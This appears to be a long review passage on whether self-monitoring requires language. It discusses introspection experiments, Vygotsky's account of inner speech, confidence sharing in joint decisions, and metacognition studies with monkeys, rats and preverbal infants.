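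Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, tested whether people would explain a choice they had never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. On three trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Many participants gave reasons that could not have influenced their choice, such as liking the earrings of a woman whose photograph they had rejected.

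*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process itself. A shopper could be wrong about why the right-hand stockings seemed best and still be right that they seemed best to her. This is a good objection to using the stocking experiment as evidence about people's knowledge of their current thoughts. Similarly, participants in the choice blindness experiments were wrong about a choice they had made a few seconds earlier, but by the time they spoke, they may have liked the face in front of them and so described their current thoughts correctly.

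### Mistakes about current opinions

Carruthers relies on a different kind of experiment to show that people also misreport their current thoughts. Researchers ask students who oppose higher tuition fees to write an essay in favour of them. Some students believe they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they agree freely. Carruthers reports that afterwards only the students who agreed freely express much weaker opposition to the increase, although both groups write equally good arguments.

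Carruthers thinks these students feel bad because they seem to have freely done something harmful. When the questionnaire arrives, they mentally try out possible answers and choose one that makes what they did seem less bad. If researchers first ask how important the issue is, the students say it matters little, and then report the same opposition to the increase as before. Carruthers argues that if they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying and would feel worse.

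This argument assumes that the students' opinions have not really changed, but Nisbett and Wilson read such experiments differently. In one study they describe, Bem and McConnell (1970) had people write an essay against their own views and then asked them what they had thought a week earlier. The essay writers said they had held their new opinion all along. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these people had changed their minds without noticing. If so, they were wrong about their past opinions but right about their present ones.

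Carruthers replies that students change their answers only when they have a chance to express an opinion, and that a question could hardly give them a new belief on the spot. The second claim is the weakest step in his argument, because people often make up their minds when someone asks them a question.

A large replication has also cast doubt on the role of free choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Writing an essay against their own views shifted people's reported attitudes, compared with writing on a neutral topic, but those who were free to refuse did not differ significantly from those with little choice. Carruthers's explanation depends on a difference between these two groups. A simpler explanation is that people partly persuaded themselves by writing the essay.

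### Thoughts without words or images

Some of Hurlburt's participants report definite thoughts without words or images, which are a different problem for Carruthers. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique (2011) write in their review *Inner Speech* that, in a study by Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, people reported inner speech in about 26% of samples on average and these wordless thoughts nearly as often. If the reports are accurate, people are sometimes conscious of a thought that has no sensory form, which Carruthers says is impossible.

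Carruthers thinks fast interpretation can explain the reports. Suppose the bleep sounds while a woman in a supermarket is looking from one cereal box to another, and she says she was wondering which was cheaper. Her mindreading system could have inferred this from what she was looking at and doing, so quickly that she seemed simply to know it. Someone standing next to her might have guessed the same.

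This explains the supermarket case well. It would be harder to explain why a woman on a bus reports wondering whether her brother will keep his job. Nothing around her suggests that thought, so Carruthers would have to say that she had just had some relevant image or words and failed to notice or remember them. That is possible, since people's descriptions of their own experience are often unreliable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

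Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest that a wordless thought is inner speech that stops early. The brain prepares a message to put into words but stops before selecting any sounds, and the person becomes conscious of the message alone. If they are right, Carruthers is wrong that only sensory states become conscious. But these thoughts would still depend on the brain's system for producing speech, so they would not show that people can know their thoughts without using any of their capacity for language.

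### What evidence would favour either side

Rimkevičius (2020) explains in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* that Carruthers counts new predictions among his theory's advantages. To test the theory, researchers need cases where interpretation and direct access would lead to different results. Correct self-reports are not enough, because someone with good evidence can interpret herself correctly. A few mistakes are not enough either, because they also fit the view of some philosophers that people know certain thoughts directly and infer others. Carruthers complains that these philosophers have not explained when people use each method. One possible answer is that people know their current thoughts directly and infer causes, which fits the experiments on stockings and faces.

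The best evidence for direct access would be people knowing one of their own thoughts when they could not have worked it out from anything they sensed. For example, researchers could ask participants to choose silently between two charities, and later see which one they gave money to. An observer would have the same background information and watch the participants' faces and movements. If participants who reported no words or images could say which charity they had chosen much more accurately than the observer could guess, that would count against Carruthers. But it would be difficult to make sure that a brief inner "yes" or a glimpse of a logo did not give them the answer. Researchers have more control over language models, because they can alter an internal state and then ask the model about it.

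People who have trouble understanding other minds could provide another test. Carruthers believes that one system interprets both oneself and others, and he cites studies of autism and schizophrenia in support. If someone were very bad at working out what others thought but reported her own thoughts as accurately as anyone else, that would be strong evidence against a single system. The comparison would have to allow for the extra evidence people have about themselves, such as inner speech, which might be easier to interpret than a stranger's behaviour.

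The strongest support for Carruthers's view would be a finding that people sincerely misreport ordinary, current thoughts and make the same mistakes as an observer with the same evidence. The essay experiments would come closer to showing this if researchers also looked at what the students did next. If a student said that she now supported higher fees but signed a petition against them a few minutes later, it would be more likely that her opinion had never changed and she had misreported it.

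## The view that language teaches self-monitoring and self-control

Bermúdez and Carruthers mainly discuss what inner speech does for adults. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1934, was more interested in how people acquire it. He believed that children learn to direct their own thinking by using on themselves the words that adults use to direct them. This claim is about development, so it could be true even if adults can monitor themselves without words.

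### From other people's instructions to inner speech

Vygotsky's account has three steps. Imagine a four-year-old doing a jigsaw puzzle with her father:

1. Her father directs her with words. He asks "does that piece fit?" and tells her to turn it round. He does most of the monitoring, and she moves the pieces.
2. When she does a puzzle alone, she says similar things aloud to herself. Psychologists call this private speech.
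3. Over several years, her private speech becomes silent. It also becomes shorter, so that "does that piece fit?" might shrink to "fit?", because she already knows which piece she means.

John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought that children's speech to themselves simply gets quieter until nobody can hear it. Vygotsky thought that its grammar and meaning also change. In an example from Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, the word "interview" in someone's inner speech might stand for an appointment, her worry about it and her need to prepare. Fernyhough and Borghi (2023), in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, add that people can reverse these changes. When a task is hard or stressful, they may return to full sentences or start talking aloud.

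### What studies of private speech found

Most children begin talking to themselves in their second or third year and do so more often until about age five. After that, this private speech gradually becomes harder for others to follow, and more children report inner speech. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, almost all children go through this stage, and later research has largely supported Vygotsky's view that private speech is related to how hard a task is and how well children do it. But children also talk to themselves during pretend play and to practise language, so not all private speech is an attempt at self-control.

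One study used the Tower of London, a planning puzzle in which children move rings between poles to match a pattern. Children who talked themselves through the puzzle more also tended to remember similar-sounding words less well than different-sounding ones, a sign that they were rehearsing the words silently. This suggests that children start using silent and spoken words for mental tasks at around the same stage.

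It is hard to tell from such correlations whether talking helps. The girl may solve more of the puzzle because she asks herself whether each piece fits. Or she may talk because she has already noticed that a piece doesn't fit, in which case she is only putting her monitoring into words. Children with better language may also be better at puzzles for unrelated reasons. And children both talk more and make more mistakes on hard puzzles, which could make helpful talk look harmful.

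Counting children's remarks is also an unreliable way to measure how much they talk to themselves. Silent children may not use speech to guide themselves, or they may be using inner speech all the time. Even if talking helps, it may only help children remember a plan, as it can in mental arithmetic. To find out, researchers would need to change what children say and see which kinds of mistakes become more common.

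### Asking oneself questions

Vygotsky's account leaves open how asking herself a question could help someone, since it gives her no new information. The philosopher Keith Frankish offered an answer in 2018. He thinks much of the mind's work is automatic, and that people use inner speech to give these automatic processes smaller problems that they can solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues.

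The whole decision is too complicated to settle automatically, so she silently asks herself, "What will it be like?" The question brings back memories of earlier parties, and from them she predicts that Henry, an annoying colleague, will come. She tells herself, "Henry will probably be there." Hearing this makes her automatically imagine an evening with Henry and the effort it would take. She concludes, "I can't face that; I won't go." Each sentence expresses the result of one automatic process and sets off the next. Because the decision depends on these sentences, Frankish counts them as part of the thinking.

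The same method could help someone check her reasoning. If the woman who got 308 for 17 times 24 asks herself "is that big enough?", she may automatically compare it with 340 and see that it is too small. But something has to prompt the question. If she asked it because the total felt wrong, she had already begun to monitor her answer without words, and the question helped her find the mistake. Mental images might also replace some of the sentences. An image of Henry at last year's party could lead straight to the thought of enduring him again, although it is harder to see what image could replace the general question "What will it be like?"

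Frankish also believes that people can commit themselves through inner speech. In another of his examples, someone silently says "I will go to the gym today". He thinks this both expresses a decision and commits her to acting and reasoning accordingly, much as saying it to a friend would. Similarly, "I won't go" commits the woman in the party example to declining the invitation and not reconsidering every time she sees a colleague.

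If Frankish is right, words could lead people to monitor themselves even when they feel no doubt. An accountant who has resolved to check every total, for example, will check even the ones that look right. But a promise to oneself is weaker than a promise to a friend, because the person who made it can cancel it whenever she likes. Frankish explains what a silent commitment would be, but experiments are needed to show how often such commitments change behavior and whether they work better than wordless intentions.

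### Learning to share confidence

Shea and colleagues give language a more social role. They argue that much self-monitoring, in people and animals, is automatic and need not be conscious. For example, skilled typists slow slightly on the keystroke after an error, and this slowing depends on different factors from their ability to report the error. If the brain can adjust its own work this way, it is unclear why people also need to be able to think or say "I'm not sure".

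Shea and colleagues propose that people need explicit metacognition, the conscious and reportable kind, to work together. Information about how reliable a perception is can directly influence behaviour within one brain, but other people have no access to it. If two hunters disagree about where a rabbit went, it helps if each can say how good a look they had. In the bolder version of the proposal, people evolved explicit metacognition to coordinate with others, and only later used it to manage their own thinking when alone. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is limited.

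Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, propose that people learn explicit metacognition from one another, including how to tell doubt apart from other feelings. This is not easy. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face changed how confident people were in an unrelated visual judgement. A coach who tells a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up" may stop her from mistaking excitement for a sign that she is unprepared.

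People also have to learn what their feelings indicate. They tend to believe statements that are easy to process, but when experimenters made false statements easy to process and true ones difficult, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give a similar lesson when they warn that an obvious answer on a test may be a trap. Finally, people have to learn to express confidence in a way others understand.

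The best evidence for the proposal comes from teaching. Heyes and colleagues cite studies in which schoolchildren who learned to set goals and question themselves got better at mathematics and learned more from texts. Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on their confidence in a visual task. Their calibration improved in both that task and a memory task, so what they learned was not specific to the visual task.

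None of this shows that people need teaching to develop the ability. Teaching can improve an ability that people develop without it, as coaching does with running. Evidence from different cultures is also inconclusive. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Heyes and colleagues knew of no cross-cultural research on how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They also knew of no twin studies of how far people inherit that ability.

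People can learn from one another without language, for example by picking up signs of confidence, such as an upright posture, through imitation. Heyes and colleagues suggest that peek-a-boo may help a baby learn the difference between certainty and surprise, and they leave open whether explicit metacognition requires language. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* ties explicit metacognition more closely to language, tracing it to conversation, in which people have to notice when they have not understood and ask the speaker to clarify. It attributes the spread of explicit metacognition to genes, cultural learning or, more likely, both.

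### When two people decide together

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether sharing confidence helps people make decisions. Two people each watched a screen that briefly showed two displays of six striped patches, one after the other. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer, and then the experimenters told them whether it was right.

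The researchers measured sensitivity, meaning how well a person or pair could detect small differences in contrast. They compared the results with several models of what the two people might be telling each other. In the model that fitted best, they tell each other how confident they are and the more confident person gets their way. If their individual sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that their sensitivity as a pair will be at most:

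s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two people with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 could reach about 1.27 together, which is 27% higher than the more sensitive person alone. But if the weaker person's sensitivity is only 0.3, the pair reaches about 0.92 and would do better to ignore the weaker person. The pair breaks even when one person is about 0.4 times as sensitive as the other.

| Experiment | Pairs | What was different | Did pairs beat their better member? |
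|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Free discussion, then the correct answer | Yes |
| 2 | 11 | Visual noise secretly added for one person, both or neither | Only when both had equally clear displays |
| 3 | 14 | No discussion, only each person's choice | No |
| 4 | 11 | Discussion, but never the correct answer | Yes |

In the second experiment, most pairs below the 0.4 threshold did worse than their better member, as the model predicted. This can happen because a statement of confidence combines the strength of a person's impression with the precision of their vision. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. One might have a strong impression from noisy vision, and the other a weaker impression from more precise vision. If they only say how sure they are, neither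 learns how good the other's eyesight is.

These experiments are good evidence that people can exchange useful information about their own certainty, but weaker evidence that they need words to do it. The third experiment prevented all discussion, not just statements of confidence, and in the others the partners could have learned something from each other's hesitation or tone of voice. People can also share confidence without speaking. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* cites research in which partners who interacted physically, through devices that let them feel each other's movements, agreed faster without becoming less accurate.

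Words may still help if both people use them in the same way. If one says "fairly sure" when she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner says it when he has a 90% chance, they can't tell whose judgement to trust. Fusaroli and colleagues (2012), in *Coming to Terms*, studied how pairs talked during a joint visual task. Abney, Dale and colleagues (2014), in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, say these were the same conversations that Bahrami's group had studied for accuracy. Partners tended to pick up each other's ways of speaking, but doing so in general did not improve their decisions. Pairs did much better when they settled on the same words for the task itself, including words for how confident they were.

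This finding is correlational, so pairs who already understood each other well may have made better decisions and also come to use the same words. A shared vocabulary also does not make the partners' confidence more accurate. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which partners kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and made worse decisions together than alone.

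### Do children only learn labels?

A sceptic could say that children already have signals of doubt and only learn what to call them, and some evidence supports this. Infants who cannot yet talk sometimes ask for help when they don't know an answer, and three-year-olds can show how sure they are by pointing to pictures on a confidence scale. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a basic capacity for automatic self-monitoring.

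But labels can change what people do with a signal. A pupil who has learned that an easy answer may be a trap will recheck an answer she would once have trusted, even if it feels just as easy as before. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* fits this distinction between a signal and its use. Its results suggest that children may produce signals about their own accuracy and about other people's separately, but interpret both in the same way, perhaps because they use words such as "know" and "sure" for both.

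Researchers could test the sceptic's view by teaching children words for certainty and then giving them an opt-out task, in which they can decline a hard question for a small guaranteed reward. If the children had learned only labels, their confidence ratings should improve but not their choices about which questions to decline. If they also chose better, the teaching would have affected how they monitored themselves or how they used what they noticed. A comparison group would need the same practice and attention from adults but would not be taught the words.

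### A skill that outlasts the words

If language teaches self-monitoring, people may need words to acquire the skill but not to use it later, just as Clark's chess player eventually stopped needing her sentence about the queen. Adults who lose their language should then keep much of their ability to monitor themselves, while people who had little access to language as children should have more trouble developing it. Vygotsky himself, though, thought that inner speech continues to guide adults' thinking. Blocking it should therefore impair their thinking somewhat, unless inner speech has become so condensed that repeating irrelevant syllables hardly interferes with it.

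The prediction about people who had little access to language is hard to test because they have usually also missed much of the conversation and schooling that other children get. If they were poor at judging their own certainty, the cause could be a lack of words or a lack of teaching. Good performance, however, would be strong evidence that people can acquire the skill without language.

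## The view that monitoring works by feeling, and the evidence from animals and infants

Animals never learn a language and infants have barely begun to, so if they can monitor their own thinking, that kind of monitoring doesn't need words. The philosopher Joëlle Proust believes they can. In a 2013 book, she proposed that people and many animals monitor themselves through feelings, such as the feeling that a name is about to come to mind. In her account, these feelings guide what they do next without their having to think about their own thoughts.

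### Feelings as predictions of success

Someone may feel that she knows an actor's name but be unable to retrieve it. *How does metacognition work?* (2016) compares three explanations of this feeling. She might have direct access to the stored name, or she might infer what is in her memory. The third explanation, Proust's, is that she has no access to the name, and her brain uses cues she is unaware of to predict whether the search will succeed.

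The cues reflect how the mental work is going. A search for a name may start at once or slowly, bring up one candidate or several competing ones, and settle quickly or drag on. The person feels that the name is close and keeps trying if the cues are good, but stops trying and looks it up if they are bad.

Proust (2019) calls monitoring by feeling "procedural" metacognition, because it is more like knowing how to do something than knowing a fact. She counts an activity as cognitive if its goal is to get information. A monkey trying to remember a picture could therefore monitor its own cognitive activity by predicting whether it will succeed, even if it has no concept of memory. *The Representational Structure of Feelings* adds that beliefs can guide a decision in place of a feeling but can't fully suppress the feeling. A student who knows that a chapter seems easy only because she has just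 read it may decide to test herself, but the chapter will still feel easy.

### Koriat's cues and Thompson's feeling of rightness

Experiments that Asher Koriat published in 1993 support the view that such feelings rest on cues. People memorised short nonsense strings of letters and later tried to recall them. The more letters they came up with, the surer they felt that they would recognise the whole string, even when the letters were wrong. If people could inspect their memories directly, wrong letters should not have made them more confident. Koriat concluded that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind and how easily. The feeling is usually a good guide, because most of what comes to mind is correct.

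The psychologist Valerie Thompson found something similar in reasoning. She asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. But answers that came quickly tended to feel right whether or not they were correct. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same problem in hurried reasoning, where people overlook something relevant and their answer seems correct because it came easily.

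Thompson's "feeling of rightness" could explain why the hospital visitor might never have caught his faulty inference. "She has a blue badge, so she's a nurse" feels right because it comes to mind immediately. If it had felt slightly wrong, he would have been more likely to think again.

All of these experiments tested adults who spoke a language and reported their feelings in words or numbers. Researchers studied animals and infants to find out whether monitoring by feeling works without language.

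### Why declining a hard question is weak evidence

The first experiment of this kind, which J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995, used a dolphin that learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. Pressing a third paddle replaced the current tone with one that was very easy to classify. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle for low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where the dolphin made the most mistakes.

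The dolphin seemed to know when it was unsure, but the psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes three simpler explanations. The dolphin may have learned that tones just below 2,100 Hz seldom bring a reward, and treated them as a third kind of tone with its own paddle. It may have noticed its own hesitation and learned to press the third paddle whenever it hesitated. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because, on hard trials, it had no strong tendency to press either of the others.

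Hampton had tried to rule out these explanations in a 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, which then disappeared. After a delay, the monkey chose between two symbols. One led to a test in which it had to find the picture among four, and a correct answer earned a peanut. The other let the monkey skip the test and receive a food it liked less. On some trials only the first symbol appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.

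Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests can show whether a monkey declines tests at random. For example, a monkey that remembers the picture on six trials out of ten and guesses on the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right, would get 70% of forced tests right. If it declined at random, it would also get 70% of its chosen tests right, but if it declined whenever it had forgotten, it would get all of them right. Hampton's monkeys did better on chosen tests than on forced ones, so they were not declining at random.

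The monkeys could not have learned to avoid particular pictures, because the pictures changed every day. They also had to choose before the four pictures appeared, so they had no answer to hesitate over, and declining did not compete with touching a picture. Hampton then ran trials in which no picture appeared at the start, and the monkeys declined most of these tests. According to Foote's *Play It Again* (2010), they declined them more often than normal tests from the first session, before they could have learned that such trials go badly. They also declined more often after long delays.

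Hampton also considers whether a monkey might have recognised from its posture or level of arousal that it had not been paying attention, and learned to decline the test in that state. But this explains the trials without a picture only if we assume that seeing a picture is what makes the monkey attentive.

### Bets and hints

*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2007) tested whether rhesus monkeys could judge an answer they had already given. Two monkeys saw six pictures, one after another, and then had to find one of them among nine. Before they learned whether they were right, they placed a bet. The high bet won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one, while the low bet always won one. The monkeys could exchange the tokens for food.

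A high bet gains three tokens if the answer is right and loses three if it is wrong. On average, it beats the one token from a low bet only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a monkey that always bet high would lose out on answers it was unsure of. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

They had first learned to bet in three other tasks, judging the length of lines, the number of items and the size of circles. They bet sensibly on the first day of the picture task, so they can't have been relying only on what they had learned about particular lines or circles.

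In a second experiment, the monkeys had to touch four pictures in a fixed order. On half the trials they could ask for a hint, which made the border of the next correct picture blink. A monkey that used a hint earned a less desirable reward, a banana-flavoured pellet instead of an M&M. Over four sessions, the monkeys asked for fewer hints as they learned the order. Asking for a hint is a kind of control that goes beyond declining, because the monkey seeks the information it lacks.

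Hampton points out that the monkeys answered more slowly both when they were wrong and when they bet low. They could have learned to bet low after a slow answer, and this rule would work just as well in a new task. But if Koriat and Thompson are right, people also use the speed of an answer to judge whether it is correct. A monkey using its own slowness would be relying on a crude version of the same cue, and tracking something about its own performance that it could not learn from the pictures alone.

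Kornell's monkeys needed a lot of training, which is a further reason for suspicion. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by giving each of 120 monkeys a single trial. The monkeys watched a person who appeared to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Those that saw where the food went tended to search there. Those whose view was blocked tended to peer into the centre, where they could check both hiding places. With only one trial, the monkeys could not have learned to do this from reward during the experiment, though they may well have learned earlier in life that it helps to look for food they have not seen.

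### A model that declines without doubt

Researchers had come to rely on two signs of metacognition in animals: they decline harder tests more often, and they do better on tests they choose than on tests they are forced to take. *Metacognition in animals* questions whether these signs are enough. In 2008, Smith and colleagues, who believe that some animals have metacognition, showed that a very simple model could produce both.

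A 2007 experiment with rats by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal illustrates the model clearly. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. Before the levers appeared, the rat could usually choose to skip the test for three pellets. The rats skipped more tests when the noise was of medium length and so harder to classify. On these noises, they were less accurate when forced to take the test than when they chose to take it.

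In the model, each noise has a place x on a scale from 0, the shortest, to 1, the longest. The pull of the "short" lever fades as x increases, and the pull of the "long" lever fades as x decreases. Declining has a small constant pull c, because it always brings some food. A simplified version is:

short = e^(−3x),  long = e^(−3(1 − x)),  decline = c

The rat makes whichever response has the strongest pull. If c is 0.3, it declines whenever a noise seems to lie between about 0.40 and 0.60, so it declines the hardest tests. It also does better on the tests it chooses than on forced tests. The same noise does not always seem equally long, and the rat is most likely to put it on the wrong side of the middle when it seems close to the middle. By declining those tests when it can, the rat avoids most of the mistakes it would make if forced to answer.

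No part of the model represents doubt. A LessWrong post, *Metacognition in the Rat*, makes a similar point about the rats, which needed only to register that a noise was "medium". Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, accepts that such models undermine the evidence from his own experiment. He thinks they also reproduce Hampton's results, including those from trials without a picture. In the model of Hampton's experiment, a memory fades over time, and the monkey declines when the memory becomes weaker than a constant tendency to decline.

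This is a serious objection to the rat experiment, but less so to Hampton's. When his monkeys made their choice, none of the four pictures was on the screen, so a strong memory of a bird, for example, would have had to make a monkey more likely to choose an unrelated symbol that meant "take the test". The monkey would then be using the strength of its memory to decide whether to rely on it, which is close to what Proust means by monitoring. The model shows that a simple mechanism can do this, but monitoring may not require anything more complex.

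Smith, Beran and colleagues, in *Animal Metacognition*, reply that learning from reward explains some of the key results poorly. One of their arguments relies on experiments with delayed feedback. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, humans and monkeys moved between quite different tasks and learned how they had done only after a whole block of trials, with the results out of order, so they could not connect a reward with any particular response. Crystal answers that the simple models can reproduce this pattern too. He wants researchers to write an equally explicit model of metacognition and then look for an experiment in which it and the simple models predict different results.

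### Rats that wait for a reward

Crystal and Foote tried such an experiment themselves. After hearing a noise, rats sometimes had to take the test, sometimes had to hear the noise again, and sometimes could choose. If rats ask for a repeat when they know they have not heard well, they should do worse after chosen repeats than after forced repeats, because forced repeats also include trials when they heard well the first time. The rats showed this pattern on difficult noises. In her 2010 dissertation, Foote concluded that the experiment showed metacognition. When she and Crystal published the work in 2012, they concluded that other parts of the data did not fit and the results cast doubt on their earlier finding.

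Adam Kepecs and colleagues obtained better evidence from rats in 2008. Their rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to one side or the other depending on which odour was stronger. In one version, a correct choice brought a reward only after a delay, so the rats had to decide how long to wait. After easy mixtures, they waited longest if they had chosen correctly and gave up soonest if they had chosen wrongly. After hard mixtures, their waiting times fell in between.

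A rat that had only learned which mixtures tend to bring a reward would wait equally long every time it smelled the same mixture. The imprecision of smell can explain why these rats did not. If the boundary is at 50%, a mixture that is 70% odour A might seem like 72% on one trial and 63% on another, and the rat will choose correctly on both. It will choose wrongly only if the mixture seems to be below 50%, and then it will usually seem only just below, at perhaps 48%. If the rat's confidence is the distance between what it smelled and the boundary, it will have very low confidence when it makes a mistake on an easy mixture like this one.

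Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, fired as this calculation predicts. Lak, Costa and colleagues, in *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, later silenced the area. The rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times followed their confidence less closely. The brain can therefore make a decision without being able to use information about how good it was. This is close to the separation between the object level and the meta-level in Nelson and Narens's framework, and it involves no words. Kepecs's group has since found neurons in the same area that track confidence in the same way whether rats are judging smells or sounds, so the signal is not tied to one sense.

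### Results that differ between species and tasks

Results with pigeons are mixed. An experiment published in 1999 suggested that they might decline tests they would fail, but later work raised doubts. Some researchers have since reported positive results with other tasks. Capuchin monkeys do less well than rhesus monkeys. In the experiments where animals can look into tubes for hidden food, only some capuchins looked more when they had not seen the food go in.

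Two studies of rats from 2023 had conflicting results. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of four rats looked for information when it would have helped them. The sample was small, but all four behaved alike and came from the strain that Foote and Crystal had used. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats had to look behind themselves to find out what to do. They looked back much more often than in a simpler task where they could see everything they needed. They also looked back less with practice, whereas they should have done it more if they had only learned that looking back was rewarded in one task and not in the other.

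The most consistent evidence comes from rhesus monkeys. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown taught monkeys to decline hard tests. They continued to do so in three new perceptual tasks and then in memory tests, including one where they decided whether to take the test before it appeared. She considers this provisional evidence that they use a general signal such as uncertainty. In 2009, Hampton considered introspection only the most likely explanation of his own results. In 2019, he wrote that some of what monkeys do appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

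### Infants who ask for help

Human infants can ask another person for help, which the animals in these experiments did not do. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, either in view of the infant or behind a curtain. After 3 to 12 seconds, the infant pointed to a box and received whatever was under it. Half of the infants had first learned that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The other half had to choose alone.

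Infants who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Guessing would give 50%. Being able to ask a parent may simply have made the task more fun, but then these infants should have given more correct answers in total. They gave about the same number of correct answers and fewer wrong ones. In other words, they asked for help mainly on trials where they would otherwise have made a mistake. The improvement came entirely from infants who used the option:

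| Infants | Number | Pointed to the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose alone | 40 | 56% |
| Could ask for help but never did | 14 | 56% |
| Could ask for help and did | 24 | 72% |

Two more infants asked for help every time and never pointed.

The infants also asked for help more often when they had seen the toy but had to remember it for longer, so they had not simply learned to ask whenever the curtain hid it. On these trials they still did better than the infants who chose alone, with 69% correct against 57%. They are unlikely to have learned from reward, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask more often as the experiment went on. The infants who had to choose alone sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials, which is evidence against the idea that infants turn to a parent automatically when nothing comes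 to mind.

The difference between the groups was modest, though, and only 21 infants contributed to the main analysis of difficulty. The experiment also doesn't show that infants can monitor themselves without any language. Twenty-month-olds understand many words, and those who never asked for help tended to have smaller vocabularies, although the difference was not statistically significant. But children generally don't begin to talk about mental states until their third year, so the result is good evidence that they can act on their own uncertainty before they have words for it.

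Goupil and colleagues go further, arguing that the infants must have been conscious of their uncertainty, because they communicated it. But in training, the infants had learned that looking at a parent made the toy appear. Some may have looked in order to get the toy, without meaning to tell anyone that they were unsure.

Infants also act on confidence without asking anyone. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) reports that infants persisted longer in a choice when it was correct, and used their confidence to stay with it or change their minds. When they were wrong, their brains produced a signal that accompanies error detection in adults. *I don’t know but I know who to ask* (2020) reports that a younger group, aged 12 months, looked for information from adults who were likely to have it.

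### Carruthers's alternative

Peter Carruthers accepts that these animals and infants choose sensibly but denies that they represent their own states of mind. In his view, a monkey with a faint memory of a picture only weakly expects to get a peanut. The test feels risky, so the monkey takes the safer food, much as it might refuse a long jump. Its unease is about what will happen, not about its memory. Carruthers explains the search for information by what he calls "basic questioning", a state like curiosity. A monkey that looks into a tube wants to find out where the food is, but it need not think "I don't know where the food is".

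The rewards in the rat experiment fit this explanation well. A rat that guesses between two levers earns three pellets on average, the same number it gets for declining. Declining therefore could not raise a rat's average unless the rat did worse than chance, though it may have brought the pellets sooner. It did remove the risk of getting nothing.

Defenders of animal metacognition usually reply that monkeys transfer their choices to new tasks and make them before the test appears. These are good replies to the claim that animals only learn which stimuli bring a reward, but they work less well against Carruthers. A monkey could feel the same unease about risk in any task, and a weak memory could produce that unease before the test appears as easily as during it.

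An experiment could test the part about risk by keeping the monkey's odds of success the same and changing the reason for them. On some trials, the monkey would see food go into one of two boxes and then have time to forget which. On others, a machine would randomly pick which box got the food after the monkey had chosen. Another look at the boxes would help only when the monkey had forgotten. If it gave up some food for another look only on those trials, it would be responding to more than risk. Carruthers could still say that it was curious about the boxes and not thinking about its memory.

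Proust's better reply is that the signal depends on how the animal's mental work is going, as well as on the evidence about the world. Koriat's participants became more confident when letters came to mind, whether or not the letters were correct. If monkeys bet more on pictures that were easy to see but no easier to remember, they would be making a similar mistake, which would suggest that they too rely on the ease of their own processing. In *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, Beran and Friedlein set out to test whether such ease changes monkeys' bets, and noted that very few researchers had studied the question in animals.

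Even that result might not persuade Carruthers, who could say that ease only makes a reward seem more likely. The disagreement is now largely about whether to define metacognition strictly or leniently. It matters less for the question of whether monitoring needs words, because on either account an animal can change what it does without language when its memory or evidence is poor.

### Doubting an answer and criticising an inference

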